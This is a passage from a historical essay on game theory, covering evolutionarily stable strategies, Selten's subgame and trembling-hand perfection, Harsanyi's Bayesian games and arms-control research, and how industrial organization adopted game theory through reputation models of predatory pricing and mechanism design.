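The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory in a 1973 *Nature* article, "The Logic of Animal Conflict", to study why animals of the same species so often settle fights by display, without serious injury. William Hamilton had suggested in the 1960s that natural selection could select among behaviours as if they were strategies. An animal need not calculate anything, since the payoff is the number of its offspring, and strategies that produce more offspring become more common.

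The best-known example is a simplified game that Maynard Smith developed later. Two animals compete for food worth 40 units of reproductive success. *Hawks* fight until one of them is injured, which costs the loser 100. *Doves* only display, and retreat from a hawk. Two hawks average (40 − 100)/2, or −30 each, and two doves average 20. A hawk that meets a dove gets 40 and the dove gets 0. If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk averages

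−30p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 70p,

and a dove averages 20(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 0.4. If hawks become more common than that, doves do better and increase, and if hawks become rarer, hawks do better. The population therefore returns to 40 per cent hawks.

Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy *evolutionarily stable* if a few mutants cannot invade a population that uses it. Let E(s, t) be the payoff to an animal that uses s against one that uses t. Then s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy t, either

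- E(s, s) is greater than E(t, s), or
- the two are equal and E(s, t) is greater than E(t, t).

Any evolutionarily stable strategy forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, because no mutant does better against it. A second condition applies when a mutant does equally well against the common strategy. The common strategy must then do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. This rules out some Nash equilibria. In the hawk and dove game, it also gives a reason for the proportions in a population to settle down, which Nash had left out of the unpublished pages of his thesis.

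Biologists took up game theory too late to have kept it going through the 1950s and 1960s, but they contributed substantially to it. Weintraub notes that some economists and political scientists later adopted the biologists' approach because it let them use game theory without assuming that people reason as well as the theory had required.

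## Harsanyi's hidden information and Selten's credible threats

In the early 1960s, Nash's equilibrium had two defects that made it hard to use in economics. First, players had to know one another's payoffs, but a firm rarely knows its rival's costs. Second, an equilibrium could depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. Reinhard Selten, a mathematician who worked for an economics professor in Frankfurt, dealt with empty threats in 1965. John Harsanyi, an economist at Berkeley, dealt with unknown payoffs in a three-part article of 1967 and 1968.

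### A threat nobody would carry out

An incumbent firm has a market to itself, and another firm is thinking of entering. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 4. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate it, which gives each firm 2, or start a price war, which costs each firm 1. The table lists the incumbent's possible plans as columns, with the entrant's payoff first.

| | Accommodate if the entrant comes in | Fight if the entrant comes in |
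|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Entrant enters | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |

The game has two equilibria in pure strategies, and Nash's definition does not distinguish between them. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates it. In the other, the incumbent plans to fight and the entrant stays out. The entrant would lose 1 by entering, and the incumbent has no reason to change its plan because the plan doesn't affect its payoff unless the entrant comes in.

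But if the entrant came in anyway, the incumbent would accommodate, because accommodating would give it 2 and carrying out the threat would give it −1. If the entrant works this out, it expects 2 from entering and ignores the threat. Solving a game this way, from the last decision to the first, is called *backward induction*.

Selten's 1965 paper generalized the idea. A *subgame* is the part of a game that follows from a point at which the player to move knows everything that has happened. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach if they all follow those strategies. The incumbent's decision after entry is a subgame in which fighting is not the best choice, so only the equilibrium with entry is subgame perfect.

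Gul (1997) explains in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists* that theorists had missed this because they assumed a table of strategies contained everything that mattered about a game, and treated the order of moves as a detail of notation. Von Neumann had encouraged this view in 1928 by letting players choose complete plans at the start. But a table does not show whether a player must keep to a plan or can change it later.

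The difference matters because a real commitment would make the threat work. Suppose the entrant has seen a signed contract that requires the incumbent to pay a penalty of 4 if it doesn't fight. Accommodating would then give the incumbent 2 − 4 = −2, which is worse than the −1 from a price war, so the entrant stays out and the incumbent never has to pay. Schelling had described such commitments in 1960, and with subgame perfection theorists could test exactly whether a threat needs one.

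Selten came to subgame perfection through a specific problem, not a search for a general principle. He had been running experiments on a market in which customers are slow to change suppliers, and he found the game too hard to solve. In *Reinhard Selten*, his autobiographical essay for the Nobel Foundation, he says he then solved a simplified version and found many equilibria, one of which seemed natural. He defined subgame perfection to describe what set that one apart. He published the paper in German and did not suspect that people would later cite it almost entirely for that definition.

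Gul thinks Selten's idea also exposed a gap in what economists believed about market entry. They had assumed that established firms keep rivals out by charging low prices, but had not asked why a rival should expect prices to stay low once it had entered.

### The trembling hand

Selten soon saw that his definition did not rule out every empty threat. Suppose the entrant can build either a large plant or a small one, and the incumbent learns that the entrant has come in but not which plant it built. Either plant gives the same payoffs as before. The incumbent no longer knows everything that has happened, so its decision does not begin a subgame. The only subgame is the whole game, so the equilibrium with the empty threat satisfies his definition.

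In 1975 Selten proposed a stricter condition. He assumed that players sometimes make mistakes, as if their hands trembled, so every move has at least a tiny probability. An equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if it is the limit of equilibria in games with such mistakes as the probability of a mistake approaches zero.

Let ε be the probability that an entrant who means to stay out comes in by mistake. The incumbent's average payoff is then

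- 4(1 − ε) − ε, or 4 − 5ε, if it plans to fight, and
- 4(1 − ε) + 2ε, or 4 − 2ε, if it plans to accommodate.

Accommodating is better for any ε above zero, so the plan to fight cannot be part of such a limit. This also holds when the incumbent cannot see which plant the entrant has built. Gul points out the oddity that, to define perfectly rational play with this method, one has to consider what players would do if others were slightly irrational.

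### Twenty towns

In 1978 Selten published the *chain-store paradox*, a puzzle about his own theory. Suppose a chain has shops in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a different rival decides whether to enter after seeing what happened in the earlier towns. The payoffs in every town are those of the entry game.

In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to frighten, so it accommodates. It accommodates in every earlier town too, by the same reasoning as in Flood and Dresher's hundred rounds. All twenty rivals enter and the chain earns 40.

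A chain that fought the first three entrants and frightened off the other seventeen would earn −3 + 17 × 4 = 65. Even if it had to fight seven times before the rest gave up, it would earn 45. Selten accepted the logic of backward induction, but he wrote that in the chain's position he would fight and expect this to deter entrants. Economists later explained such behaviour with reputation models, which depend on Harsanyi's work and assume that the rivals are not quite sure of the chain's payoffs.

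### Payoffs the other player cannot see

So far, the entrant has known that a price war would hurt the incumbent. In practice, the incumbent's costs might be so low that it would gain from one. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) wrote that a major deficiency of game theory was that it dealt almost only with players who know the whole game.

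The obstacle was an endless chain of beliefs. The entrant's choice depends on its beliefs about the incumbent's payoffs. The incumbent may need to know what the entrant believes, the entrant may need to know what the incumbent thinks it believes, and so on. If beliefs are probabilities, each step requires probabilities about the probabilities in the previous step. Luce and Raiffa had tried to include such beliefs in 1957, but according to Giocoli's *Three alternative (?) stories on the late 20th-century rise of game theory* (2008), their complicated method led nowhere.

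Harsanyi replaced the chain with a lottery. Before play begins, chance draws a *type* for each player, which covers everything he knows privately, including his payoffs and his information about the others. Each player sees only his own type, but all of them know the probabilities of the draw, called the *common prior*. The players are then like people at a poker table, who know what is in the deck but not what the others hold, and game theorists already knew how to analyse poker.

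In the entry game, suppose that with probability p the incumbent is a tough type, which gets 3 from a price war and only 2 from accommodating. Otherwise it is the ordinary type. The tough type will fight and the ordinary type will accommodate, so the entrant's average payoff from coming in is

−1 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − 3p.

The entrant's expected gain is positive only if p is below 2/3. If p is 0.5, the entrant expects to gain 0.5 and enters. If p is 0.7, it expects to lose 0.1 and stays out. An ordinary incumbent then keeps its payoff of 4, although it would have given in at once if the entrant had entered.

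Harsanyi's solution concept is the *Bayesian equilibrium*, named after Thomas Bayes, whose rule shows how to revise probabilities in the light of new information. A strategy now gives an action for every type the player might turn out to be. In equilibrium, for each player i and each type tᵢ, the chosen action a makes the following sum as large as possible:

Σ P(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), t).

Here t₋ᵢ stands for the other players' types, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ) for what those types do, and t for everyone's types. P(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) is the probability player i assigns to the others' types once he knows his own. Harsanyi showed that these equilibria correspond to the Nash equilibria of the game with the lottery, so by Nash's theorem, one exists if there are finitely many players, types and actions.

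Bayesian equilibrium alone does not rule out empty threats. For any p, there is a Bayesian equilibrium in which both types of incumbent plan to fight and the entrant stays out. Eliminating it also requires Selten's condition, which applies here because the incumbent knows its own type when it decides.

Nuclear threats raise the same problem. NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war in Europe, though carrying out the threat could have been suicidal. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, notes that in the simplest games such a threat is either completely credible or worthless. With types, credibility becomes a matter of degree, because p is the probability the opponent assigns to the other side really preferring to retaliate.

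### How one lottery replaces an endless chain

The entrant's information can also vary. Suppose it reads a market report before deciding, and the incumbent does not know whether the report is alarming or reassuring. The table gives the common prior.

| | Tough incumbent | Ordinary incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming report | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Reassuring report | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An entrant with an alarming report puts the probability that the incumbent is tough at 0.35/0.5, or 0.7, and stays out. An entrant with a reassuring report puts it at 0.25/0.5, or 0.5, and comes in. An ordinary incumbent expects entry with probability 0.25/0.4, or 0.625, while a tough one expects it with probability 0.25/0.6, or about 0.42. The same four numbers that produce these beliefs also determine what the entrant believes about the incumbent's beliefs, and so on for as many steps as one likes.

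Economists had used such lotteries before, as William Vickrey did in his 1961 analysis of auctions. Gul thinks Harsanyi's achievement was to argue that the method covers every kind of private information. Uncertainty about what an opponent can do, for example, can be treated as uncertainty about payoffs. Suppose an army does not know whether its enemy has enough guns for a certain attack. One can model the attack as available to every type of enemy, but give the types without enough guns a payoff so low that they would never choose it.

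In 1973 Harsanyi also used types to answer the old question of why anyone would play a mixed strategy and leave an important decision to chance. Suppose Holmes's payoffs on the train depend very slightly on his mood, which Moriarty cannot see. Holmes goes on to Dover in some moods and gets off at Canterbury in others, and he always has a reason for his choice. To Moriarty, he still seems to choose Dover two times in five.

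### What the disarmament agency asked for

Harsanyi read the first version of his paper at a Princeton conference in April 1965. That autumn he took it to the small workshop in Jerusalem, where Selten remembers heated discussions about it. Aumann and Maschler took part, and the meeting began a long collaboration between Harsanyi and Selten. The National Science Foundation and the Ford Foundation funded Harsanyi's article.

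The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency soon brought the four men together again. The agency was responsible for the American side of the arms talks with the Soviet Union in Geneva. It asked Mathematica, a consulting firm that Oskar Morgenstern and Harold Kuhn had founded in Princeton, whether game theory could help. O'Neill says that Herbert Scoville, a director at the agency, prompted the funding. Mathematica's team also included Gérard Debreu, Herbert Scarf and Martin Shubik, and it often met for several days at a time near Washington.

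Aumann's *Foreword* (2015) to a book on repeated games describes the problem. Neither side in Geneva knew how many weapons the other had, and the number each side kept mattered, not the number it destroyed. Aumann and Maschler, later joined by Richard Stearns, asked whether one side could learn anything about the other's arsenal from its tactics in earlier rounds of talks. The same players met repeatedly and each had private information, so answering the question required combining two existing theories.

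Other members of the team studied the arms race itself. In a 1968 model by Selten and James Mayberry, two countries buy weapons and divide a prize in proportion to their forces. If the prize is worth 100 and each weapon costs 1, a country with x weapons facing a rival with y nets 100x/(x + y) − x. In equilibrium both countries buy 25 weapons. Each gets half the prize, as it would have if both had bought one weapon, but together they have spent 50 on arms instead of 2.

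### When to use a secret

A player who acts on private information reveals some of it. Suppose one side knows whether its arsenal is large or small, while the other thinks the two equally likely. In every round the informed side chooses top or bottom, and the other chooses left, middle or right. Both see the moves, but the uninformed side does not see the payoffs. The game is zero-sum, and the table shows the informed side's payoffs, which are invented.

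| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large arsenal, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Large arsenal, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Small arsenal, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Small arsenal, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the informed side ignores what it knows, the other side can always play right, where the payoffs of 2 and −2 average to 0. If the informed side reveals its arsenal, the other side plays middle against a large arsenal and left against a small one, and the payoff is again 0.

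The informed side does better by revealing part of the truth. Suppose it picks one move at the start and repeats it in every round, choosing top with probability 3/4 if its arsenal is large and 1/4 if it is small. When the other side sees top, it raises its estimate of the probability of a large arsenal from 1/2 to 3/4. It would then lose an average of 3 a round by playing left, and 1 by playing middle or right. If it sees bottom, its position is the mirror image. The informed side therefore gets 1 a round, because the other side hasn't learned enough to hold the payoff to zero.

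Aumann and Maschler found the general rule. Let u(q) be the value of the game if the informed side ignores its information and the other side thinks the arsenal is large with probability q. In this example, u is 1 when q is 1/4 or 3/4, and 0 when q is 0, 1/2 or 1. In a very long game, the informed side can get per round the height, at the starting estimate, of the lowest concave curve that is never below u. Here the curve runs straight from one peak to the other, so its height at 1/2 is 1. Sorin, in his review of the collected papers in *Reviews and Comments*, explains that if the game lasts n rounds, the informed side can exceed this per-round amount by at most a constant divided by √n.

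In Geneva, however, both sides had secrets. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns showed that a game of this kind may have no value if it goes on for ever. Each side wants the other to use its information first, and in an endless game both can keep waiting. In a foreword excerpted in the blog post *Repeated Games, by Jean-François Mertens, Sylvain Sorin, Shmuel Zamir* (2015), Aumann explains that if the talks must end, both sides have to use their information gradually from the start, before it becomes worthless. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir later proved that the values of these finite games approach a limit as the number of rounds grows. This limit gives the approximate value of a long negotiation even if its length is unknown, but it does not show how to conduct one.

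### What the agency received

Mathematica delivered three reports, in 1966, 1967 and 1968. They founded the theory of repeated games with incomplete information, but few people had access to them. In 1978, Sorin had to get copies from a colleague. MIT Press did not publish the main chapters until 1995.

Selten wrote that the group produced nothing of practical value for the agency but was "very successful" because of its theoretical advances. O'Neill came to a similar view from outside the group. He found the papers too technical to influence political scientists, who took up the approach again only in the late 1980s.

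The theorists answered a version of the agency's question, but to apply the answer, a negotiator would have needed payoffs for both governments and agreed probabilities for the size of each arsenal. Most of the results also concerned zero-sum games, although both governments stood to gain from a disarmament agreement. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns had less complete results for games with shared interests. They found cases in which both sides would be better off cooperating but no equilibrium allows it, because neither can trust what the other reveals.

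### What the players must have in common

Harsanyi's method requires that players have the same prior and that the structure of the game be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An entrant in a real market has at best a rough estimate of p, and the incumbent can only guess at that estimate.

One reply is to put the disagreement into the model. If the incumbent is unsure of the entrant's estimate, the estimate can become part of the entrant's type, as the market report did. But then both firms have to know the probabilities of the two reports. If they are unsure of those too, the model has to be expanded again to include that uncertainty.

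Mertens and Zamir showed in 1985 that this process need not go on forever. They constructed a set of types large enough to include every coherent chain of beliefs. Aumann thinks this fully justifies Harsanyi's use of types. The construction removes the worry that some beliefs might not fit into any such model, but it does not show that people can reason with so large a model or that their beliefs come from a common prior.

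The usual defence of the common prior is that reasonable people differ only because they have had different experiences, so they would have agreed before anyone had private information. Yet two investors may read the same reports about an incumbent and still disagree, one putting p at 0.5 and the other at 0.8. They could bet on whether the incumbent is tough, at odds that lead both to expect a profit. A common prior rules out such a bet if each knows the other's estimate, but people make bets like this all the time.

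In the third part of his article, Harsanyi extended the theory to players whose beliefs do not fit a single prior. Each type can still choose its best action given its own beliefs, so equilibrium still makes sense. But a theorist who may choose each player's beliefs freely can explain almost any behaviour, so the theory then predicts very little.

The common prior is easier to accept in some applications than in others. Harsanyi suggested treating each player as drawn at random from a population of different types. This suits an insurance company, which has records of thousands of drivers and can estimate how many are careless. The Geneva talks fit the idea much less well, because there was only one Soviet Union and so no population from which to make such an estimate.

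Selten did not expect ordinary people to reason as his definitions require. Herbert Simon's work had convinced him around 1958 that human rationality is limited, and he came to believe that economists had to study it by experiment rather than invent it "in the armchair". He kept running experiments while he worked on the theory of ideal players.

Even ideal players may not know which equilibrium to expect. Nash's "unsolvable" game of 1951 has two good candidates, and Harsanyi's and Selten's methods rule out neither, because neither relies on hidden information or an empty threat. The two men spent about eighteen years on a theory that would select a single equilibrium for every game. They rejected two fairly complete versions before publishing a third in 1988.

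## How economics adopted game theory in the 1970s and 1980s

By 1975 game theorists could analyze private information and rule out empty threats, but most economists still didn't use their methods. Specialists in *industrial organization*, the study of firms and their markets, had the most obvious use for a theory of rivalry, but their research and teaching drew little on the mathematical work on oligopoly. By 1990 they were writing most of their theory as games.

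### Dating the change

Giocoli dates the start of the boom to the last third of the 1970s. In 1980 the *Journal of Economic Literature*, which publishes surveys for the whole profession, ran an article by Andrew Schotter and Gerhard Schwödiauer on the new interest in game theory. Many economists still had to learn the theory. *Noncooperative Game Theory for Industrial Organization* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) introduced them to it, and takes up almost seventy pages of the *Handbook of Industrial Organization* (1989). The handbook's editors described a "recent and ongoing revolution" in which economists were re-examining the whole of microeconomics as strategic interaction. Klevorick's review, *Directions and Trends in Industrial Organization* (1991), quotes the phrase and agrees that there was "no turning back".

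Textbooks show when economists began to expect ordinary students to know game theory. Giocoli, in *Postwar game and decision theory*, names two that marked its conquest of economics: Jean Tirole's *The Theory of Industrial Organization* (1988) and David Kreps's *A Course in Microeconomic Theory* (1990). Kreps covers standard material in his first ten chapters, then games and private information, and ends with a chapter on the design of institutions. When Nash, Harsanyi and Selten won the Nobel Prize in 1994, graduate students were already learning their work from such books. A few years later, Bagwell and Wolinsky called game theory "the standard language of industrial organization".

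Most of the change therefore took place between about 1978 and 1990. The evidence comes largely from industrial organization, so the dates for economics as a whole are less exact. Giocoli suggested searching journal databases to weigh the possible causes but did not do so himself.

### Economists who could use the theory

Economists were much better mathematicians in 1980 than they had been in 1944. By Debreu's count, less than 3 per cent of the *American Economic Review*'s refereed pages contained simple mathematics in 1940, while nearly 40 per cent contained more advanced mathematics in 1990. The profession could not have adopted game theory without this mathematical training. But training alone does not explain the timing, because the mathematical economists of the 1950s could follow Nash's proof and still ignored his games.

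S. Abu Turab Rizvi proposed a more specific cause in 1994. The most ambitious mathematical economists of the postwar years worked on *general equilibrium*, the theory of how prices balance supply and demand in all markets at once. Arrow and Debreu had proved in 1954 that such prices exist. Their successors hoped to show that there is normally only one such set of prices and that markets move towards it. Between 1972 and 1974 Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu proved that the usual assumptions about consumers are too weak to prove either result.

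An economy with two goods, wheat and cloth, shows the difficulty. Let *excess demand* be the amount of wheat people want minus the amount available. It is positive when wheat is very cheap and negative when wheat is very expensive, so it must be zero at some price in between. But the three men showed that rational consumers can together produce an excess demand curve of almost any shape between those extremes. For instance, the curve may cross zero three times. At prices just above the middle crossing, people want more wheat than there is, which pushes the price up, away from that equilibrium.

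According to Giocoli, Rizvi argued that gifted theorists then left general equilibrium for game theory. The dates fit well, but anyone who left because general equilibrium allowed too many outcomes would have met the same problem in repeated games, where the folk theorem allows a very wide range of equilibrium outcomes. Many leaders of the boom had also never worked on general equilibrium. Rizvi's argument explains where some of the new game theorists came from, but not why they chose game theory.

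Business schools also supplied economists who used game theory. Robert Wilson studied at Harvard Business School in the early 1960s under Howard Raiffa, who had co-written *Games and Decisions*, and moved to Stanford's business school in 1964. His students and colleagues there included Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts, Bengt Holmström and Alvin Roth, who all became important in bringing game theory into economics. Northwestern University's business school built a similar group, which at various times included Milgrom, Roberts, Holmström and Roger Myerson.

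These schools also taught the kind of probability that Harsanyi's games require. A player in such a game has to assign probabilities to his rival's possible costs without a long record of similar rivals to count from. Von Neumann would not have accepted this, but the statistician Leonard Savage had shown in 1954 how to derive such personal probabilities from a person's consistent choices among bets. Savage wanted to give statisticians a firmer basis for their usual methods and admitted that he had failed, but economists kept his account of choice. Giocoli conjectures that business schools helped spread it because managers have to decide now, with whatever information they have. This may also explain why Harsanyi published his major paper in *Management Science*.

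### The refinement programme

For a long time Giocoli thought that refinements of Nash equilibrium explained game theory's boom. Selten had shown with subgame perfection and the trembling hand that adding conditions could improve Nash's definition, and there was always another game in which the latest definition allowed something silly. A young theorist could find such a game, propose a stricter definition and prove a theorem about it. This suited a profession that had come to model itself on mathematics. In the early years some theorists hoped to find one definition that would solve every game.

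A refinement of Nash equilibrium can rule out an equilibrium that relies on irrational behaviour, but it cannot choose between two sensible ones, such as those in Nash's "unsolvable" game. That choice depends on custom or something else outside the theory.

Giocoli later decided that his explanation was too internal to game theory. Theorists' enjoyment of refining definitions does not explain why people who studied airlines or insurance began to read their work. He now thinks that much of the work on refinements grew out of the needs of economists with practical problems. The history of *sequential equilibrium*, which Kreps and Wilson published in 1982, supports this view. The concept requires every player to choose the best action at each point given his beliefs, and requires those beliefs to be consistent with the strategies. In the same year, they applied it to an old argument about price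 wars.

### The Chicago case against predatory pricing

A firm engages in *predatory pricing* if it gives up profit now to drive out competitors and then earns more once they have gone. American courts used to believe that big firms did this often. A chain could use money from other towns to outlast a small local shop through a period of losses. The belief fitted an approach Harvard economists had developed in the 1930s, which held that markets with few firms are usually uncompetitive. The Supreme Court followed that approach closely in the 1960s.

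Economists at the University of Chicago and their allies thought courts were punishing firms for being efficient. In 1958 John McGee argued that cutting prices to drive out a rival makes little business sense. The small firm can borrow to survive the price war, since its lenders will share in the profits afterwards, and the big firm has cheaper ways to get rid of it, such as buying it. If predation is unprofitable, then a low price is nearly always competition, and a court that forbids it hurts customers. Supporters of the older view answered with rules about cost. In 1975 Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed that courts should presume a price unlawful if it is below the seller's average variable cost, roughly what it costs to produce the extra goods. But such a rule does not explain why a sensible firm would charge that price.

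Selten's chain-store paradox, in which the chain accommodates all twenty rivals, seemed to support McGee.

### How a small doubt keeps rivals out

Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, resolved the paradox in two papers published side by side in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1982. Both pairs supposed that rivals are slightly unsure what kind of firm they face.

In a modified version of Selten's example, a town without a rival is worth 6 to the chain. An ordinary chain still gets −1 from a price war and 2 if it doesn't fight, so it loses 3 by fighting and now gains 4 by frightening a rival away. As before, a rival enters if the chance of a fight is below 2/3. There is a small probability p that the chain is the tough type, which gains from fighting.

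In the last town, an ordinary chain accommodates entry, so the last rival enters unless it thinks the chain is at least 2/3 likely to be tough.

With two towns left, let p be 0.1 and suppose a rival has entered. An ordinary chain has two simple plans, and neither can be part of an equilibrium:

- If it were expected to accommodate, a price war would prove that it was tough. It would then pay to fight, at a cost of 3, to gain 4 in the last town.
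- If it were expected to fight, a price war would prove nothing. The last rival would enter anyway, and the fight would have been a waste.

So the ordinary chain randomizes, fighting one time in 18, which is just often enough for a fight to raise the last rival's estimate of the chance that the chain is tough to 2/3. The total chance of a price war is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/18 = 0.15, and a chain that has fought is tough with probability 0.1/0.15, or 2/3. The last rival is now indifferent between entering and staying out, and stays out three times in four. This gives the chain an average gain of 3, which equals the cost of the fight, so the chain is indifferent between fighting and not fighting.

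The possibility of bluffing raises the chance of a fight from p to 1.5p. Each additional town multiplies that chance by another 1.5, until a fight is certain. With k towns left, the next rival therefore stays out if p is above (2/3)ᵏ.

| Towns left | Chance of a tough chain needed to keep the next rival out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 44.4% |
| 5 | 13.2% |
| 11 | 1.2% |
| 12 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 0.03% |

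If p is only 1 per cent, the first nine of the twenty rivals stay out. An ordinary chain collects 6 in each of those nine towns and averages 2 in each of the other eleven, for a total of 76, compared with 40 when everybody knows it is ordinary. With a hundred towns, the first 89 rivals would stay out, because entry is a risk only in the last eleven.

The four economists also wrote a paper together on the repeated prisoner's dilemma for the same issue. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other simply copies his partner's last move, both may cooperate until near the end, even if both are selfish and perfectly rational. This pattern is close to how Alchian and Williams played in 1950, and the paper's explanation does not require Nash's assumption that they could not reason back through a hundred rounds.

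### What the model did to the antitrust argument

McGee had said that theories of business should "concentrate on policies that pay". Kreps and Wilson showed that predation can pay, and one consistent example refutes the claim that it never makes sense. Other economists used private information to answer McGee's point about borrowing. Lenders may refuse to fund a firm if they cannot tell whether it is losing money because of a price war or because it is badly run.

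The models also weaken the argument that predatory pricing must be futile because it is rarely seen. In 1986, in a case about Japanese television makers, the Supreme Court said that "predatory pricing schemes are rarely tried, and even more rarely successful". But in the example above, no price war occurs in the first nine towns because the threat of one is enough to deter rivals. Price wars may be rare because predation is pointless, as McGee thought, or because rivals fear it.

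The reputation theory still gives a judge little help. An ordinary chain that cuts its price is bluffing, and the bluff works only because it looks like a tough chain competing honestly. A court that sees only the prices the rivals saw can't tell the two apart either. It would need evidence about the chain's costs or plans, which the rivals did not have. Giocoli concludes that the new theory often had little effect in court, and that Chicago's arguments still dominated American antitrust cases when he wrote in 2008. The television ruling came four years after the reputation papers.

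Antitrust explains only part of the boom. The Supreme Court began to adopt Chicago's reasoning in 1977, just as game theorists were finding flaws in it. The dispute gave them a prominent subject and, as Giocoli hints, some well-paid work. But they persuaded their fellow economists, not the courts, and most areas of economics that adopted game theory had nothing to do with antitrust.

In *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition*, Wilson later surveyed models of deterrence between competing firms and offered them as a "partial analogy" for military deterrence. Economists could now offer strategists a mathematical treatment of Schelling's subject, developed for competition between firms.

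### Private information and the design of institutions

Many economists outside industrial organization came to game theory through problems of private information. In 1970 George Akerlof pointed out that buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones will pay only for average quality. Owners of good cars then keep them, which lowers the average further. Michael Spence analysed education as a signal to employers in 1973, and in 1976 Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz studied insurers who cannot tell careful customers from careless ones. They found these problems without needing Harsanyi's framework, but they had to build a separate model for each one.

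Economists could later treat all three as Bayesian games, in which people hold private information but know the probabilities behind it. Myerson, whom Giocoli quotes, thinks the economics of information began as a subject when this common framework let economists apply lessons from one market to another.

In the 1930s economists had argued about whether a socialist planner could replace the market, and Friedrich Hayek had stressed that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people. Leonid Hurwicz, who had reviewed the 1944 book, treated both markets and planning as *mechanisms*, sets of rules that turn people's messages into a decision. In 1972 he asked whether people would have reason to send truthful messages. He proved that, in a standard model of exchange, no mechanism can guarantee an efficient result while also making honesty everyone's best policy whatever the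 others do and ensuring that nobody loses by taking part.

Anyone who wants the best mechanism must choose from endless possible rules. The *revelation principle* makes the search manageable. Suppose two people bid for a painting in sealed envelopes, and the winner pays his bid. Each values the painting at some amount between $0 and $100, with all amounts equally likely, and knows only his own value. In equilibrium both bid half their value. A bidder who values the painting at $80 bids $40, wins with probability 0.8 and gains $32 on average. Now suppose a trusted agent replaces the envelopes, asks each bidder for his value and bids half of it for him. If this bidder claims a value of $60, the agent bids $30 and his average gain falls to 0.6 × $50 = $30. He could have bid $30 in the original auction and preferred not to, so he has no reason to lie to an agent who will make his best bid for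 him. The same argument works for every equilibrium of every mechanism, so there is always an equivalent mechanism in which people report what they know to a mediator and honesty is an equilibrium.

The designer therefore needs to compare only the mechanisms in which participants do best by being honest, a condition she can usually write as a set of linear inequalities. In this example, the seller does best to refuse any bid below $50, even if the painting is worthless to her. She fails to sell it one time in four, but her average revenue rises from $33 to about $42.

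Allan Gibbard published a first version of the revelation principle in 1973, for cases where honesty is each participant's best strategy whatever others do. At the end of the decade several researchers, including Holmström and Myerson, independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium. Economists then applied it to taxes, public goods, employment contracts and the regulation of monopolies. In 1982, David Baron and Myerson asked how to regulate a firm that alone knows its costs. A firm with low costs will claim that they are high unless the regulator lets it keep some profit for reporting them truthfully.

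Giocoli first favored refinements as the explanation, then antitrust, then mechanism design, and finally decided that the three worked together. I think private information deserves the most weight. It appears in nearly every part of economics, and from about 1979 economists had to learn to solve Bayesian games to work on it. The reputation models also depend on it, and it gave the refinements a practical purpose.

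Game theory also let economists keep most of what they already believed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had told them to replace the ordinary maximum problem, but in the new models each person still maximized and the result was still an equilibrium. Klevorick left open whether this amounted to a new paradigm in Kuhn's sense. Giocoli thinks it did not, because the old foundations stayed in place, but he calls it a revolution in the range of problems economists could study.

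### Fisher's complaint and Shapiro's reply

Franklin Fisher of MIT, who had been IBM's chief economic witness in a long antitrust case, wanted theory that would help with real industries. In *Games Economists Play* (1989), he granted that game theory had become "the premier fashionable tool of microtheorists" but thought it had left the study of oligopoly in poor shape. He distinguished theory that shows what must happen under broad conditions from *exemplifying theory*, which shows only what can happen. In his view, most of the new work was exemplifying, and a clever theorist could find assumptions to produce nearly any observed behaviour.

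The two firms in Cournot's market, which produce at no cost, illustrate the complaint.

- If they choose quantities once, the price is 40, as before.
- If they choose prices once, each undercuts the other until the price is 0.
- If they choose quantities every year, and the chance of another year is at least 53 per cent, they can hold the price at 60 by threatening to go back to 40 for good. They can sustain any price between 40 and 60 in the same way.

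An economist can therefore fit a model to a price of 50, and could have fitted another to a price of 0. Private information gives theorists even more freedom. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved that almost any outcome the folk theorem allows can also arise in a long game with a fixed end, if the theorist may choose which unlikely type of player to add. Kreps and Wilson got their result by adding a chain store that likes to fight entrants, and would have got a different one by adding another type.

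The journal printed a reply, Shapiro's *The Theory of Business Strategy* (1989), directly after Fisher's article. Shapiro defended the new work as a body of lessons about particular strategies, such as investing early to discourage a rival or controlling what the rival learns. He did not expect a single theory of oligopoly. Industries differ in how long their investments last, how quickly firms can change prices and who knows what, and a model can show how each difference affects which strategies are profitable.

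Shapiro's view fits what economists had long seen in practice. F. M. Scherer had already written in the first edition of his industrial organization textbook, quoted by the Cato Institute, that under oligopoly "virtually anything can happen". If firms behave in so many ways, a theory with one answer would be wrong most of the time. But economists can use a collection of models for prediction only if they know which one fits an industry before they see the result, because a model chosen afterwards only redescribes that result.

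On this point the evidence at the time favoured Fisher. Klevorick found the handbook's first volume "overwhelmingly theoretical", and there was a lot of theory even in the volume on applications. The editors had planned a survey of evidence on how contracts shape firms, but it never arrived. Klevorick wanted to know, for example, whether companies pay executives as incentive theories suggest. He also noticed that the chapters on the firm cited almost no recent psychology, although psychologists had found that people regularly misjudge probabilities.

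### A language before a record of prediction

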